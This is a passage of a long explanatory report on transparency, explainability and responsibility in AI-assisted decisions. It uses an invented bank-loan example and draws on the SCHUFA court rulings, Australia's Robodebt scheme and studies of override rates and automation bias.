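# Transparency and explainability of AI systems that affect decisions: what a human must be able to see

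## What transparency and explainability mean for a system that affects decisions

Laws, technical standards and ethical codes call for transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all when those systems affect decisions about people. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its use and the people answerable for it. Explainability is the ability of a system and its operators to explain the system's behaviour, or one decision, in a way that a particular person can understand. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, employers use it to rank candidates, and public bodies use it to select claims for closer checks. In each case somebody may need to know the reason for a result, which can be hard to find because many of these systems derive their rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote.

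An explainability requirement specifies what people must be able to see about decisions that an AI system affects. It may be part of a statute, a purchasing contract or a company's own policy, and writing one requires clearly defined terms. A *decision system* is an AI system whose output informs, recommends or makes a decision about a person. The *output* is what the system produces, such as a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a text or an action. The *supplier* builds or sells the system (the EU AI Act uses the word "provider"), and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. The *decision-maker* is the person who uses the output to help them decide, or who may override it. The *affected person* is the person the deployer makes a decision about.

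### The loan example

An invented example shows how these roles differ. A bank buys a credit score from a supplier. An applicant with an income of $50,000 a year and an account balance of $4,000 asks the bank for a loan. The supplier's model uses the applicant's data to calculate the score, which a loan officer at the bank can override. The bank refuses the loan. The bank is the deployer, the loan officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the affected person. An auditor, who may work for the bank, a regulator or an outside firm, later checks how the bank uses the score.

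### Rival definitions

Writers define transparency and explainability differently. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), transparency starts with disclosing that AI is in use. It also covers how developers build and train the system and how it operates in its field, but generally not source code or proprietary datasets. The OECD acknowledges that the term "carries multiple meanings". It defines explainability more narrowly, as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it, well enough to challenge it.

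Software engineers have defined the word differently. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation and finds that they disagree on how much an explanation has to achieve. One requires the information to make any representative of the target group understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to certify compliance, because a letter that leaves one typical applicant puzzled fails the first definition but may pass the second.

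Leue and her co-authors' own definition uses the looser verb and adds a purpose. An explanation is a piece of information *I* that contributes to a representative *R* of a target group *G* understanding a matter *X*, in a context *C* and with a goal *θ*. In the loan example, *G* might be refused applicants, *X* the refusal, *C* the days after the bank's letter arrives and *θ* a decision on whether to complain. If the goal is instead to get the loan next year, the same information may not be enough. The definition also allows one system to explain another, which suits a bank that must account for a score it bought.

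Later in the same paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the wording to require that the information be provably correct and measurably helpful. The OECD text sets neither condition. Requiring correctness is sensible, since a fluent but false reason can lead an applicant to fix the wrong problem. Proving it is harder. The paper's argument relies on systems that engineers have modelled from the ground up, and its case study is a traffic management system at a road junction. A bank that buys a learned credit score will seldom have a model of that kind, so it will usually be unable to prove that its explanations are correct.

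Interpretability is the least settled term. According to Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, some authors separate it from explainability, while others use the two interchangeably or treat the difference as secondary. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, added a footnote after publication acknowledging that they had presented another paper's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. The taxonomy in their chapter makes transparency a part of explainability, whereas *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats explainability as a further requirement that builds on transparency. Both the chapter and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) draw on the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, the chapter for transparency as disclosure of a model's technical properties and the pathology review for transparency as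 a property of the whole system and its governance.

The rest of this report uses transparency and explainability as defined at the start, and interpretability as a property of the model alone. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its logic by reading it, without a separate explanatory tool, which is close to the definition in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). A bank can therefore be transparent about a score that nobody can interpret, or own an interpretable model and tell its applicants nothing.

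### The system in general and the single decision

The bank can publish general information about the system once, because it is the same for everyone. This includes the fact that the bank uses a purchased score, what kinds of data go into the score, how often it is wrong and how to ask for a review. An explanation of one decision concerns a particular applicant's income and balance, so the bank has to produce a new one each time.

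A general description of a system and an explanation of a single decision cannot replace each other. Even a full description will not show that the bank recorded the applicant's $50,000 as $5,000. A careful explanation of one refusal can reveal that error, but not that the score leads the bank to refuse people from one district twice as often as their neighbours, because that pattern exists only across many cases.

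The OECD lists several ways an organisation might explain a single decision: by giving the main factors, the factors that determined the result, the data or logic behind the outcome, or the reason a similar-looking case ended differently. These are not equivalent, because an applicant who is refused a loan that a colleague with the same income received will learn more from a comparison of the two cases than from a ranking of factors.

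The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* and *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), make a related distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the people who designed and deployed the system acted responsibly, while an outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result. The Turing Institute adds that where a human played a meaningful part in the decision, the affected person should also learn how and why that human reached the judgement, which a list of the model's inputs would not show.

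### Two questions that come before the model

The questions of who is responsible for the decisions the system affects and how its information is acted on come before any question about the inside of the model.

The bank has to answer the question about responsibility by naming whoever must defend the refusal and can reverse it. For the question about use, it has to show how the score led to the refusal: whether a low score ends the application automatically, whether the officer reads it with the rest of the file, and how much trouble an override causes.

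These questions come first because a model's output is not yet a decision. Microsoft's guide to impact assessments (2022) gives the example of an invented hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. Staff can use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators can use them to schedule nurses. Staff could also use them to deny treatment when the hospital looks likely to be full, and an insurer could refuse to pay for any stay longer than predicted. Microsoft classes these last two uses as unsupported. The model is the same in all four cases, so a patient could not learn from an explanation of its internals how the prediction had been used.

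Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, reach a similar position from an assessment of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. They treat transparency as a relation between a system and a person. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions, which are those that follow from the person's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. They write that why a candidate was rejected is a question about a process with acceptance criteria, rival candidates and people who decide, and "is not a question about an algorithm". They also warn against judging the whole process by the quality of one component. For example, lending can be unsound even when the credit score is accurate, if officers apply the score to a kind of loan it never covered.

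Responsibility matters for a more practical reason as well. An explanation that reaches only people without the power to change the decision corrects nothing.

Existing checklists come close to this pair of questions but don't match it. In Microsoft's impact assessment template (2022), teams whose systems inform decisions by or about people answer "Who will use the outputs of the system to make decisions?" and "Who will decisions be made about?" Their answers identify the officer and the applicant, but not what the officer does with the score. Responsibility is covered in a separate entry on who oversees and controls the system. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) proposes a principle of "explicability" that combines how a system works with who is responsible for the way it works. This gives accountability the same weight as understanding,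 which many definitions fail to do, but the principle applies to the system rather than to the decision made with it. The supplier may well be responsible for how the score works while the bank remains responsible for refusing the applicant.

One objection is that responsibility itself depends on the model's internals. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI which gives reasons is often the most suitable way to ensure that someone can properly bear responsibility for a decision based on its output. The objection has force, because a loan officer who has no idea why a score is low is badly placed to answer for relying on it. But Baum and colleagues also start from the human. They first argue that closing gaps in moral responsibility often takes a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision,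 and then turn to what that person needs to know. The human comes first logically, even though a supplier chooses its type of model long before a bank assigns a loan officer to use it.

### Glass boxes, black boxes and three causes of opacity

A *glass box* is a model whose decision logic a person can read and follow, such as a short table of points for income, balance and past defaults. (Some authors use the term for a set of visible checks around an unreadable model; this report always labels that sense.) A *black box* is a model whose learned logic even experts cannot follow by inspection, or whose owner keeps that logic secret. Both labels depend on the observer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) states that opacity varies with the person looking, and its definition of a glass-box model requires that developers and domain experts understand the model directly. The definition does not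 mention loan applicants, so a model could meet it even if none of the people it scores could understand it.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity that earlier debate had often conflated. The first is secrecy, where the owner conceals how the system works, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since code and statistics mean little to most readers even when they can see them. The third is the complexity of the learned model, which can keep even an expert with full access to the code and numbers from understanding it.

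A single refusal can involve all three, and each needs its own remedy. Disclosure to the public or to a trusted inspector deals with secrecy. Plain language and training help with lack of skill. For complexity, the options are a simpler model or a separate method that approximates what the complex one did. A rule that simply bans "black boxes" is therefore unlikely to work as intended. If a regulator forced the supplier to publish its code, the secrecy would end, but the applicant would still be unable to read the code, and the supplier's engineers might be no closer to understanding what the model had learned. The OECD's reluctance to extend transparency to source code is reasonable for the applicant but harder to defend for the auditor, who may need that access.

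### What the applicant, the officer and the auditor want to see

The same refusal gives each person in the loan example different things to find out.

| Person | About the system in general | About this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That the bank uses a purchased score; what kinds of data feed it; whom to ask for a human review | The data the bank used and where it came from; the main reasons; whether a person considered the case; how to challenge the result |
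| Loan officer | What the score predicts; for which applicants it is unreliable; when and how to override it | Which inputs pulled the score down; how uncertain it is; what relevant facts in the file it leaves out |
| Auditor | Error rates, overall and by group; how often officers override the score, and with what results | The inputs, model version, score and officer's action as the bank logged them, in enough detail to reconstruct the case |

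Much of the applicant's row corresponds to what the Alan Turing Institute calls rationale, data and responsibility explanations, which cover why a decision was made, what information was used, and who is accountable and can be contacted. The officer's row is similar to a requirement in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) that the people who oversee a system understand how to interpret its behaviour, when to override it and how to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough checking. The standard also requires teams to test whether these people can do so. For the auditor, *Human-controllable AI* calls for logs that record the input data, the algorithm version and any human intervention for each decision.

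The people with the most at stake in an AI system do not necessarily get the most information about it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems and products, and 56 policymakers. Among the users, 28% said that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey covered tools such as chatbots, which people mostly choose to use, and did not sample people who had been turned down by a decision system. Current practice may serve those people even less well, because they chose neither the score nor its supplier, but the survey does not establish this.

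The table also doesn't show that the information is split between the supplier and the bank. The supplier has the model and knows which inputs it weighs, while the bank has the application file and the record of what the officer did. To find out whether the score used the correct balance of $4,000, the applicant needs the bank's record of what it sent and the supplier's record of what the model received. Brännström and colleagues point out that when obligations are divided between supplier and deployer, the information needed to answer people's questions is divided too. If the bank's contract gives it no right to the supplier's record, even a willing loan officer cannot tell the applicant whether the score used the correct balance.

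## Finding out who is responsible for the decision

Before it refuses anyone, the bank can find out whether it lacks a right to the supplier's records. To do so, it has to write down who influences a refusal and what each of them controls, sees and has to defend.

### Building a responsibility table

Finding out who is responsible starts with a sentence that states who did what to whom, and when the decision took effect. "The bank refused the applicant's loan when the officer closed the file" states a decision, while "The applicant received a low score" only describes an output. The timing matters because it shows who could still have changed the result. If a low score closes the file automatically, the refusal takes effect when the system scores the application, and the officer only informs the applicant.

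The next step is to list everyone who shaped that decision. One test is whether the applicant might have got the loan if a given person or organisation had acted differently. By this test, the list includes the supplier, the bank, the loan officer and whoever hears appeals. It also includes the person who set the threshold, the score below which the bank normally refuses. That person is easy to forget and may never see an application, but a small change in the threshold can affect more applicants than any single officer does.

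Each party on the list gets three entries. *Control* is what they could change that would alter the result. *Sight* is what they can look up without another organisation's permission. *Answer for* is what they must justify, and to whom. The table needs a mark wherever a party must justify something they cannot see, or controls something nobody asks them to justify. For the invented loan example, the table might look like this.

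| Party | Controls | Can see | Answers for | Where duty and sight come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model's inputs and weights; when the model changes | The data the model received, the model version and the score | The quality of the score, to the bank | Does not see what the bank did with the score |
| Bank, through its head of consumer lending | Whether to buy the score, for which loans, and on what contract terms | The application file and the score, but not the model | The refusal, to the applicant and the regulator | Must defend a refusal whose main reason may lie with the supplier |
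| Credit-risk manager who set the threshold | The score below which the bank normally refuses | Refusal and default rates, but not individual files | The loan portfolio's losses, to the bank's management | Shapes every refusal but justifies none of them to an applicant |
| Loan officer | Whether to override the score in this case | The file and the score, but not the reasons for the score | The explanation, to the applicant | Must explain something the officer cannot see |
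| Appeals reviewer | Whether the refusal stands | The file, the score and the officer's notes | A fair second look, to the applicant | Cannot check whether the model received the correct balance of $4,000 |

The bank can close this kind of gap by giving the responsible person the missing information or by assigning the duty to someone who already has it. The officer and the reviewer need the supplier's reasons and records. The credit-risk manager already has the relevant figures, but should be required to defend the threshold when complaints show that it leads the bank to reject the wrong people. Some gaps should stay open, since the supplier, for example, doesn't need to read an officer's notes about an applicant's divorce.

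Five rows may be too few. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes AI-assisted decisions as chains that can also include a cloud provider, the developer of an underlying general-purpose model and other suppliers. An AI agent that acts on its own output makes the chain longer.

### When the supplier's score is itself the decision

The supplier might object that it only sells a number and that the bank makes the lending decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, took this position with a woman called OQ in the court papers. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she applied for a 5,000 euro loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the lender, TeamBank, a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down. SCHUFA's records held no negative payment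 entries about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in December 2023. Its judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, and everyone accepted that SCHUFA's processing was automated. To assess the score's effects, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's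 score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

The court's supporting argument is close to the one behind the table. If only the bank made the decision, the applicant could not demand the GDPR's information about automated decisions from the credit agency. The bank could not supply that information either, "because it generally does not have it". The court therefore placed the duty on the organisation that holds the information. It also follows that such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

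A deployer can therefore no longer show that a human decides just by pointing to an employee who signs the refusals. That depends on what else the employee weighs and how often applicants with low scores still get loans. TeamBank said that the score was one factor among many, alongside checks on income and existing debts. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which took the case back after the CJEU's ruling, still applied Article 22 in late 2025. One of its reasons was that TeamBank used a scorecard built specially for the loan product, and a lender is unlikely to commission a tailor-made score and then give it little weight.

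The CJEU did not hold that scores always determine lending, and German courts have disagreed about who must prove whether a score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts a regional court in Bayreuth, which presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise, with higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich, which required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual refusal. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that courts in Dresden must now rehear the cases. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether the company makes its decision about the contract depend decisively on the score.

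Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that after the rulings SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, is more critical and sees a dangerous precedent, even though SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. The rules on proof may matter more than the wording of the test, because a refused applicant cannot search the lender's files, which record how the lender uses a score.

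PayTechLaw advises lenders that want the score to count only as support for a decision to document the weight they give it, the other factors they considered and any human involvement. This advice is sound, but stronger proof that the bank's officer decides also weakens the applicant's claim under Article 22 to an explanation from the supplier. An explainability requirement can avoid this problem by obliging the bank to obtain the supplier's reasons and pass them on, whichever of them the law treats as the decision-maker.

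The judgment's reasoning also applies outside credit. On the day the CJEU ruled, Hamburg's data protection commissioner observed that AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023). A clear example would be a ranking of job applicants that recruiters almost always follow.

### Staff who explain decisions they did not make

Some bank employees are already in the position described in the loan officer's row. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare and five in finance, and the other five used systems that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or guided hiring and marketing decisions. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the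 system. The researchers compared who issued the decision in each setting, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

In the finance interviews, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and staff told the customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers *explainers-of-record*, the people through whom an institution answers for a decision its AI system made. One banker said of refused customers: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could offer little beyond an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They believed the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result.

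The researchers call the underlying problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority over them has shifted, partly or wholly, to the AI system. This changes what a useful explanation contains. The doctors in the study kept the final say and wanted help checking their own judgement, such as a warning that a scan was of poor quality. The finance workers wanted something they could pass on to a customer, especially the cause of a refusal and what might lead to a different answer. An explanation screen that only helps the officer understand the score would not make it easier to explain the refusal to the customer.

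The study included only five finance workers, so it cannot show how common this position is. Each of the three work settings had mostly one kind of arrangement, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the arrangement from that of working in a bank or a hospital. The researchers did not interview the customers or the managers who had chosen the systems, so only the staff's accounts support the claim that the system really decided. A bank can still use these accounts to work out what to ask its own officers.

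### Blame that falls on the wrong person, or on nobody

Staff in this position may also take the blame when the decision turns out to be wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people hold a human operator responsible for a failure the operator had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

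One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that blame only them.

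Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how an operator can end up with the blame but not how often this happens. Lending also lacks the public inquiry that follows a meltdown. A bank would probably blame the loan officer quietly, recording "officer failed to override" in the complaint file without reexamining the threshold or the supplier's contract.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame either, and the usual ways of assigning responsibility leave nobody to answer for the harm.

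One reply is that someone chose to use an unpredictable system for a decision that mattered, and can answer for that choice. This works well for the loan example. The bank could not foresee this particular refusal, but it knew the score would be wrong about some applicants when it chose the score, the threshold and the appeals process.

Another reply is that the gap is a fault that design can remove. *Human-controllable AI* summarises the work of Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who tie responsibility to "meaningful human control" and borrow two conditions from the philosophy of free will. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, and the person must own that process. On this view Matthias is still partly right, since a gap remains wherever an organisation fails to meet the conditions. Baum and colleagues propose giving the responsible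 human the system's reasons, which helps with the first condition but does not give a powerless officer any control.

Matthias's argument is most persuasive about individual moral blame. An officer who could not have known that the score was wrong has arguably done nothing wrong by relying on it. The argument is much less persuasive about the bank, because a law or a contract can make an organisation answer for a refusal that no individual foresaw. Together with Elish's cases, this is a good reason to assign responsibility before the system goes into use, because after a failure the nearest employee is the easiest person to blame.

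### Telling the applicant who is responsible

The responsibility table is an internal document, and the applicant needs a much shorter version of it. Joint guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute calls this a *responsibility explanation*. The Alan Turing Institute says it sets out who is accountable, and by what mechanism, at each stage from defining the system's intended outcomes to giving the affected person an explanation. The ICO's *The principles to follow* asks organisations to assign ultimate responsibility for explainability to identified people and to designate a "capable human point of contact" for anyone who wants to query or contest a decision. The principle covers systems an organisation buys as well as those it builds.

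In the loan example, the bank could do much of this in three sentences of its refusal letter. In the first, it would state that it refused the loan, partly on the basis of a score from a supplier it names. In the second, it would identify the head of consumer lending as responsible for the rules it applied. In the third, it would give a number the applicant can call to have the case reviewed by someone who took no part in the refusal and has the power to reverse it. A job title works as well as a personal name here, and stays correct when staff change. The letter should state the reviewer's power, because a bank could read "capable" to mean only well informed.

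The guidance is not binding. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 3* describes it as good practice and states that it is not a statutory code. The full text, *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence*, dates from October 2022. According to a notice on the web version, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, and may change. The meaning of a contract that only demands "compliance with ICO guidance" could therefore change in ways the parties did not intend. Copying the relevant wording into the contract is safer.

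### How the arrangement fails

Even a fully completed table can leave a decision without an owner. If an entry reads "the credit committee", "the business" or "the model team", no particular person has to act when complaints pile up. In the workplaces Lee and colleagues studied, organisations had often introduced AI for productivity or coordination, and the workers' own roles took shape only after deployment. An auditor can check whether a decision has an owner by asking several people separately who could stop the bank from using the score tomorrow. If they name different people, or nobody, the decision has no owner.

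The supplier's contract can keep even a well-chosen owner from getting the records needed to explain a decision. Many contracts protect the model as a trade secret, and a clause that is too broad will also keep the bank from seeing the records of its own cases. Sometimes the records don't exist. Jankov and Piernot point out that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing behind a particular result. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a test run months later may not reproduce the applicant's original score. The bank should secure a right to the inputs as the model received them, the model version that produced the score and the main reasons for the score. The supplier should keep these records for at least as long as an applicant can complain.

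The last failure is a reviewer who cannot change the result. *Human-controllable AI* gives the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The system must let the doctor correct it, and the correction must take effect. An auditor can test whether reviewers have this power, which is separate from how often they use it, by putting an application with a planted error through the appeals process and following it to the point where the bank would pay out the loan. The reviewer may find the error and approve the application, but the bank's software may then send it back through the same score and threshold and refuse it again.

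## Tracing how the system's output is acted on

The bank's software sends an approved appeal back through the same score and refuses it again. A responsibility table would not reveal this loop. To find such a loop, the bank has to follow a score from when the supplier returns it to when the applicant receives the money or a refusal.

### Following one score through the bank

The bank can trace the route by answering five questions. It should answer them from the records of real applications, because a process chart describes only what managers intended. All figures here are illustrative.

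1. What form does the output take? A score of 52 out of 100 leaves the officer to judge what 52 means. The same score in red, next to the word "refuse", is a recommendation.
2. Who receives it, and when? An officer who sees the score before opening the file may read the file looking for reasons to agree.
3. What threshold turns the score into an action? There may be several. The bank might refuse automatically below 40, send scores from 40 to 60 to an officer and approve the rest. Some thresholds are informal, such as a manager's habit of querying every approval below 60.
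4. What happens if nobody intervenes? The file may wait, or the software may send the refusal after two working days.
5. What does the bank write down? It may keep the final decision but not the score the officer saw, or whether the officer opened the file at all.

The sample should include an application that was clearly refused, one that scored just below the threshold, one where an officer overrode the system, and one with no score. The last case is easy to overlook, and some software will treat a missing score as zero. The bank's policy may be that an officer decides every case, but if the software refuses any application that nobody opens within two days, no officer has decided those cases.

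### What the system does when nobody steps in

Teams filling in Microsoft's impact assessment template choose one of five descriptions of the human role for each intended use. Microsoft illustrates the descriptions with a tool that generates keywords from text. The table applies them to the loan example.

| Role of humans in the template | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| People troubleshoot when the system raises an alert, but do not otherwise oversee it | The software approves and refuses loans; staff step in when it cannot read an application |
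| The system supports hand-off to people, but automates most use | The bank can choose to have uncertain scores sent to an officer |
| The system requires hand-off to people, but automates most use | Uncertain scores always go to an officer, whatever settings the bank chooses |
| People evaluate outputs and can intervene; the system proceeds unless they do | The refusal goes out after two days unless the officer stops it |
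| People decide on the basis of the output; the system does not proceed without approval | No refusal goes out until the officer approves it |

The bank should choose a description separately for refusals and approvals. A lender that worries mainly about bad debts may require a signature for every loan it grants but send refusals automatically.

An officer needs different information from a system that proceeds unless stopped than from one that waits for approval, even though both can show the same screen. If refusals go out by default, the officer first has to know which files to open, because even an excellent explanation is useless in a file nobody opens. For that, the officer needs a queue sorted by deadline, a warning when an input looks wrong or the score is uncertain, and a statement of what will happen when time runs out.

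If the system waits for approval, every file reaches the officer, and the most likely failure is that the officer signs without reading it. The officer needs enough evidence to justify signing: the documents in the file, the main reasons for the score and any relevant facts the score leaves out.

When a refusal takes effect by default, an empty entry in the record could mean that the officer read the file and agreed, or that the officer was away. An approval step always leaves an entry, but a click alone doesn't show that anyone considered the case.

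### Robodebt, where silence produced a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a harmful default. The Department of Human Services used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the scheme was not technically an AI system. Its central calculation was simple division, so the harm did not come from a model too complex to understand.

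*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the process before and after automation. Before automation, the department compared the earnings people had reported with the figures their employers had given the tax office. This produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, wrote to the employer. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly across the period only after they had tried every possible means of getting the real figures.

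The online system, which the department rolled out fully in September 2016, reversed this order. It sent a letter giving the person 21 days to confirm their income online, then a reminder. If the person still did nothing, the system spread the tax office figure evenly over the period of employment, calculated any debt and issued a notice. The department no longer asked employers for the missing figures. It expected to carry out about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17.

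An invented example shows why averaging goes wrong. Someone earns $13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when they claim benefits. Because the employer reports a full year of employment, averaging spreads the income over all 26 fortnights at $500 each, so the person appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits.

Robodebt proceeded unless the person who would owe the money intervened. None of Microsoft's five options covers this arrangement. The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, since only 40% of people in its 2015 pilot had made contact after the first letter. Until 20 January 2017, the online system's letters did not give a telephone number.

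Responding did not always help. Glenn describes Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers while studying. She agreed online with the total earnings shown, but did not know how to correct the fortnightly amounts. The system produced a debt of $4,386.09. After she complained, a manual reassessment cut it to $507.55.

Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful. Glenn's standard was too generous, because the department had designed a process that often left it without the information it needed. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification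 of debts" in the online phase. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

An explainability requirement can state that no adverse decision takes effect merely because somebody failed to respond. This rule would be too strict for trivial decisions, but it suits decisions about debts, benefits and loans.

### Why a 2% override rate is ambiguous

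Even when an officer handles every case, the score may in practice decide the result. The usual measure is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reverse. If the score recommends 300 refusals in a month and the officer reverses 6 of them, the override rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%.

This figure is consistent with two different situations. If only 6 of the 300 recommendations were wrong and the officer caught them all, the model is good and the officer is attentive. If 60 were wrong and the officer caught 6, then 54 people were denied loans they should have received, and automation bias is a likely reason. *Error recovery*, the share of wrong outputs that the officer rejects and corrects, is 100% in the first situation and 10% in the second. A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because officers may be correcting a poor model or ignoring a good one.

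Knowing which outputs people override is more useful. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies with mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

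The auditor should therefore break overrides down by direction, by group and by whether the output was wrong. The auditor can estimate how many wrong refusals the officer let through by having a second officer decide a random sample of the 294 upheld cases without seeing the score or the first decision. This takes some staff time but needs no experiment.

### What a randomised comparison adds

A second opinion helps to show whether the refusals were right, but not whether the score caused them. To test that, the bank can hide the score from officers in a random half of cases and compare the refusal rates. Suppose 600 applications have scores in the refusal range. Officers see the score for 300 of them and refuse 294, or 98%. If they also refuse 288, or 96%, of the 300 they judge without it, the score changes very little. If they refuse only 204, or 68%, showing the score adds 30 percentage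 points to the refusal rate, which is about 90 extra refusals.

Those 90 refusals could still be correct, since an accurate score should change some decisions. The comparison helps to check this. Without the score, officers lent to 96 low-scoring applicants, and the bank can see how many of them repay, which it could not have learned if it had refused them. A bank unwilling to take the extra lending risk can run the comparison on small loans.

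The bank must keep calculating and recording the score even when officers cannot see it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. They also warn that when scores are hidden file by file, officers who have already seen hundreds of scores may judge the next file differently even if its score is hidden. Some will have come to rely on the tool, and others will have learned to ignore its warnings.

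Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, which they define for the outcomes of the people decided about. The same comparisons work for refusal rates.

- The *immediate effect* compares an officer who sees a score for the first time with one who has never seen any.
- The *habituation effect* compares an officer who has had scores all along with one who is seeing a score for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares an officer who has had scores all along with one who has never had them. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
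- The *skilling effect* compares an officer who has just lost access to the scores with one who never had it.

If the global effect on refusals is 30 percentage points, the bank would want to know whether 25 of those points appeared on the first day or built up over six months. A gradual rise could reflect growing automation bias, or it could reflect officers learning that the score is reliable. The bank would again need to check the repayment figures to tell which.

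Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomising the officers instead of the files. Some officers always see scores, some never do, and the rest start or stop seeing them on staggered dates. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. But their design needs many decision-makers, so a bank with four loan officers will have to use the file-by-file comparison instead and interpret it cautiously.

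### The college admissions experiment

Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran a large field experiment on a narrower question: if two models disagree about the same person, does it matter which score the decision-maker sees? They call the answer *algorithmic sensitivity* and define it as

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)],

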